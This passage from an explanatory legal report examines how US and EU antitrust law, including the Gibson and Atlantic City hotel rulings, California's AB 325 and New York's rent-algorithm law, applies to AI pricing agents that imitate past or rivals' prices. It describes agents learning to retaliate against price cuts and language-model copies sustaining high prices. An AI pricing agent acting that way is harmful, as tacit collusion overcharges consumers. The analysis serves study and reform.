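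The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Gibson*, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 20 April 2026, as Perlman (2026) reports in *Justices Won't Review Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Pricing Suit*. The Court's refusal came before the Third Circuit's ruling of 29 July, and it doesn't endorse the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. The Atlantic City case has gone back to the trial court. Legal reports up to September 2026 mention no petition to the Supreme Court by the hotels.

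The two rulings leave open two questions that matter for imitation. The Atlantic City complaint describes pooling data at runtime, so the court didn't decide whether pooling it only to train a model would be enough. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. The hotels could override Cendyn's software, but some firms let a vendor's agent set prices without review.

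### State laws

California has made such cases easier to bring, but it has hardly changed what firms may do. The California Legislature's *AB 325*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, but such conspiracies were already illegal. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, the term covers any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. Competitor data includes public data (Alston & Bird, 2025). The law does not affect a firm that develops a pricing tool for its own use, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

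The definition doesn't distinguish between training a model and running it. If a vendor trains a model on competitors' prices but the finished model doesn't take those prices as input, courts will have to decide whether it still "uses competitor data".

Two other provisions go further. One prohibits anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing another person to adopt its recommendations, even without a conspiracy. A vendor that makes its recommendations hard to reject could risk liability, although it is unclear when inconvenience becomes coercion. The other provision lets plaintiffs proceed if a conspiracy is plausible, without alleging facts that tend to exclude independent action. Federal plaintiffs generally must allege such facts, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). The Third Circuit's approach is closer to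 California's, but it also looks for plus factors.

New York's law on rent algorithms, in force since December 2025, covers only rental housing but addresses training directly. It applies to software that collects rents or lease data from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents. Training an algorithm on the data counts as processing. The law covers historical as well as current data, so it has no equivalent of the RealPage judgment's exception for records at least a year old. It treats a landlord that knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations as party to an agreement not to compete, and it also makes a vendor liable for knowingly or recklessly facilitating the agreement. *AB 325 and SB 763* (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith) contrasts this focus on housing with California's law, which applies to every industry.

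### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held since the 1970s that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. Independent parallel pricing is therefore lawful under Article 101, as it is under Section 1.

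*Eturas* (2016), a judgment of the Court of Justice, shows how the rule applies to intermediaries. It concerned a Lithuanian booking system that many travel agencies shared. The system's operator sent the agencies a message about capping online discounts at 3 percent, then changed the software so that larger discounts required extra steps. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice, but that sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it. An agency could rebut the presumption by showing that it had publicly objected, reported the message to the authorities or regularly given larger discounts.

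In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU Court of Justice upheld the European Commission's decision to fine a Swiss consultancy €348,000 for organising meetings for two cartels of plastic-additive makers and supplying them with sales data. The consultancy was liable even though it sold no additives, because it had knowingly helped the cartels reach their goal. A software vendor that knowingly helped a cartel in the same way could not escape liability on the ground that it doesn't compete in its clients' market.

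Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for the prices its algorithm sets, just as it is for the actions of an employee or consultant working under its direction.

Article 102 may apply when there is no agreement or concerted practice. It prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) confirm that this collective dominance can rest on tacit coordination alone. The Commission has rarely enforced the article on this basis, but it expects that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

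To sustain coordination, firms need a shared understanding of how to coordinate, a way to monitor each other, a credible deterrent against deviating, and no outside pressure that would upset the arrangement. The European Commission says that algorithms from platforms or other third parties may let even dissimilar firms coordinate, and that AI may make rivals' behaviour easier to observe. Nobody has to prove that a firm threatened or punished another, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough to deter deviation.

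Both shops in the two-shop town post their prices, so they could easily coordinate on 1.70 and monitor it. But there is a deterrent to undercutting only if the new seller's agent has learned to respond to price cuts. Article 102 therefore fits a locked-in price better than one that lasts only because nobody has tried a lower one.

Collective dominance isn't unlawful in itself, so the Commission would also have to prove an abuse. The new guidelines cover conduct that excludes competitors, and an inherited overcharge doesn't exclude anyone. To be an abuse, the overcharge would have to count as an excessive price. Excessive pricing is outside the guidelines' main scope, although their principles for assessing dominance apply to it. The guidelines bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* explains,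 but national courts and authorities may use them for guidance.

### Four cases

No court in these cases had to rule on a behaviour clone or a KL penalty. The table extends the existing American rulings to four situations, so it shows likely legal exposure rather than settled law.

| Situation | Firm using the agent | Software vendor | Developer of the underlying model | Supplier of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
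| A firm trains its own agent on rivals' public prices | Low | Low | Low | Low, unless rivals use the service to signal to each other |
| Rivals use a vendor's model trained on their pooled nonpublic data | High if they knew of the pooling | High | Low, unless it knowingly helped | High for rivals that contribute data knowing of the pooling |
| Rivals separately use the same general-purpose model | Low | Low, unless it promotes joint restraint | Low | Low, unless it passes on confidential data |
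| A firm keeps a strong KL penalty because it knows this keeps prices high | Low under Section 1, higher under the FTC Act | Low, unless it arranges the same penalty for rivals | Low | Low |

*A firm trains its own agent on public prices.* This is the new seller in the two-shop town. It made no agreement, and California's definition doesn't cover an algorithm that only one firm uses. A company that collects posted prices and sells them also faces fairly little legal risk, but firms can use public data to collude. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that published their fares, alleging that the airlines had used announcements of future fares to negotiate increases. The case ended in settlements.

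If a pricing agent was trained on a cartel's prices, the cartel's former members may be liable for overcharges by the firm using the agent. In *Kone* (2014), the Court of Justice held that EU countries can't categorically bar customers of a firm outside a cartel from suing the cartel's members when that firm raised its prices because of the cartel. Such customers must show that the cartel was likely to have this effect and that its members could have foreseen it. Customers of a firm using the agent might use this argument, but they would have to show that the cartel's members could have foreseen that an agent would be trained on records of their prices.

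*Rivals use a vendor's model trained on their pooled data.* Both hotel rulings suggest that this is the riskiest arrangement. The users' legal risk depends mostly on what they knew. If a hotel supplies current, confidential prices knowing that its competitors do the same, it gives away valuable information, which makes little sense unless it expects them to compete less in return. A client that believed the vendor kept its data separate has a much better defence.

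If the vendor pools data only for training, its clients can argue that they learn nothing about each other's current prices. Plaintiffs can answer that a trained model may pass on the old price level, or the practice of matching price cuts, without revealing any single price. New York's law settles this question for rents by covering training, but the question remains open elsewhere in the United States. In Europe, a vendor is fairly clearly liable under *AC-Treuhand* if it knew that its clients were coordinating and meant to help them.

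The developer of the general model that the vendor adapted is further removed. If the developer did not know about the pooling, it neither joined a conspiracy nor intentionally contributed to one.

*Rivals separately use the same general-purpose model.* Keppo and colleagues found that two copies of one language model can keep prices high, but *Gibson* protects firms that independently choose the same supplier, even if they know about each other's choice. California's definition could cover the model if both firms feed it competitors' prices, but the state's main prohibition requires a conspiracy.

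This could change if the supplier advertised that its model stops clients from undercutting each other. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes briefs in which US agencies argued that competitors can accept an invitation to act together simply by signing up with the same software provider. The Atlantic City complaint quotes a Cendyn executive who urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". A developer would also come closer to the pooled-data case if it trained later versions of its model on clients' confidential pricing conversations, perhaps without the clients' knowledge.

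*A firm keeps a strong penalty because the penalty keeps prices high.* A firm doesn't enter an agreement just by knowing that a price is high and liking it. The penalty could still serve as a plus factor suggesting one. A shop that stays at 1.70 passes up the immediate gain from a price cut, which looks irrational unless it expects the other shop to hold back too. But tacit collusion also depends on that expectation, so a court would want further evidence of an agreement.

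The firm's motive matters more under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the FTC act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. The FTC's claim about Amazon's Project Nessie relies on this power. An appeals court limited the power in 1984, in a case about petrol additive makers that had independently adopted similar pricing practices. The court required at least some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

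A firm that keeps the penalty to avoid costly experiments has such a reason. An internal message recommending a high λ "so that prices don't fall" would suggest the opposite. Even then, only the FTC could act, because the FTC Act gives buyers no right to sue. The motive would matter less in Europe, because the European Commission doesn't require intent to find an abuse of dominance. But the firm would have to be dominant, alone or jointly with others.

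The firm would be inviting collusion if it told its rival about the penalty and suggested that the rival adopt it too. If a vendor set the same penalty for competing clients and told each about the others, the arrangement would start to resemble the one alleged in the Atlantic City complaint.

### Proposals for reform

It may be that nobody is liable for the most direct kind of imitation. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), by the economist Joseph Harrington, offers one way to close this gap. Courts look for communication between competitors because they can't see a manager's strategy, but an algorithm's strategy can be inspected and tested. Harrington would therefore make it illegal per se to use pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as punishing a rival for cutting its price.

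Harrington suggests finding the properties to ban by simulating markets in which learning algorithms sometimes reach collusive prices and sometimes competitive ones. Researchers would look for properties that appear only in the collusive runs, then test whether banning them lowers prices without losing the benefits of automated pricing.

Later experiments have made retaliation look harder to identify. The Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied also cut their prices after a rival *raised* its price, so a test could mistake a general reaction to price changes for punishment. Matching a rival's price cut can help sustain high prices, but shops also do it to keep their customers. A ban on retaliation would also miss an agent that keeps its price at 1.70 without retaliating, or one that overcharges because its demand model is wrong. Harrington's proposal would work much better against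 agents that copy retaliation than against those that copy only a price level.

Liability could instead depend on prices. *Hotel Pricing Amici Warn Antitrust Law Must Keep Up With AI* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that two groups of outside advisers to the court in the Atlantic City case urged judges to look at the effect on prices instead of searching for human actions that software makes unnecessary. A full outcome rule would go further and hold a firm liable for a lasting overcharge, whatever caused it. That rule would cover every way past prices can influence a new agent, and plaintiffs wouldn't need access to the code.

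The main objection is that such a rule would punish firms for rational, independent decisions. The Ninth Circuit stressed that higher prices can be fully consistent with competition. Firms may raise prices because costs or demand have risen, and a court that misjudged either would penalise a competitive seller. Even Richard Posner, who argued in 1969 that Section 1 could cover tacit collusion, rejected liability without an agreement when he wrote a 2015 appeals ruling on text-message prices. Under such a rule, courts would have to decide how vigorously firms must compete, which would turn antitrust agencies into something like utility regulators.

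An outcome rule would also hold firms liable when they did not know they were overcharging. The new seller in the two-shop town might pay damages for a price it had copied in good faith. Lawmakers could reduce this unfairness by letting a firm correct its agent before it owes anything, or by protecting firms that pass a statistical audit.

Some proposals target shared pricing software but not independent pricing. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* argues that courts should at least apply the rule of reason to competitors' contracts with a common pricing vendor. An early version of California's bill would have gone further. The California Assembly described it as prohibiting the distribution of a common algorithm to two or more persons with the intent that they use it to set prices for similar products. Lawmakers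 also dropped a planned ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data. Morgan Lewis attributes that decision to worries that overly broad legislation would affect innovation.

Opponents warn that broad rules would also apply to harmless tools. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would be breaking the law. The judges replied that separate spreadsheets don't combine competitors' secrets or assure each user that the others won't undercut it. Restrictions could also reduce competitive pressure. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), whom the court cites, found that better demand forecasts can make a firm more tempted to undercut rivals when buyers are willing to pay a lot.

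Turner asked what a court could order, and the options are better for software than for people. A court can't make a manager forget how rivals react, but it could order a firm to retrain its agent without rivals' past prices, or to test lower prices independently. The order would have to address the cause, because removing the KL penalty would not lower a price that is already locked in.
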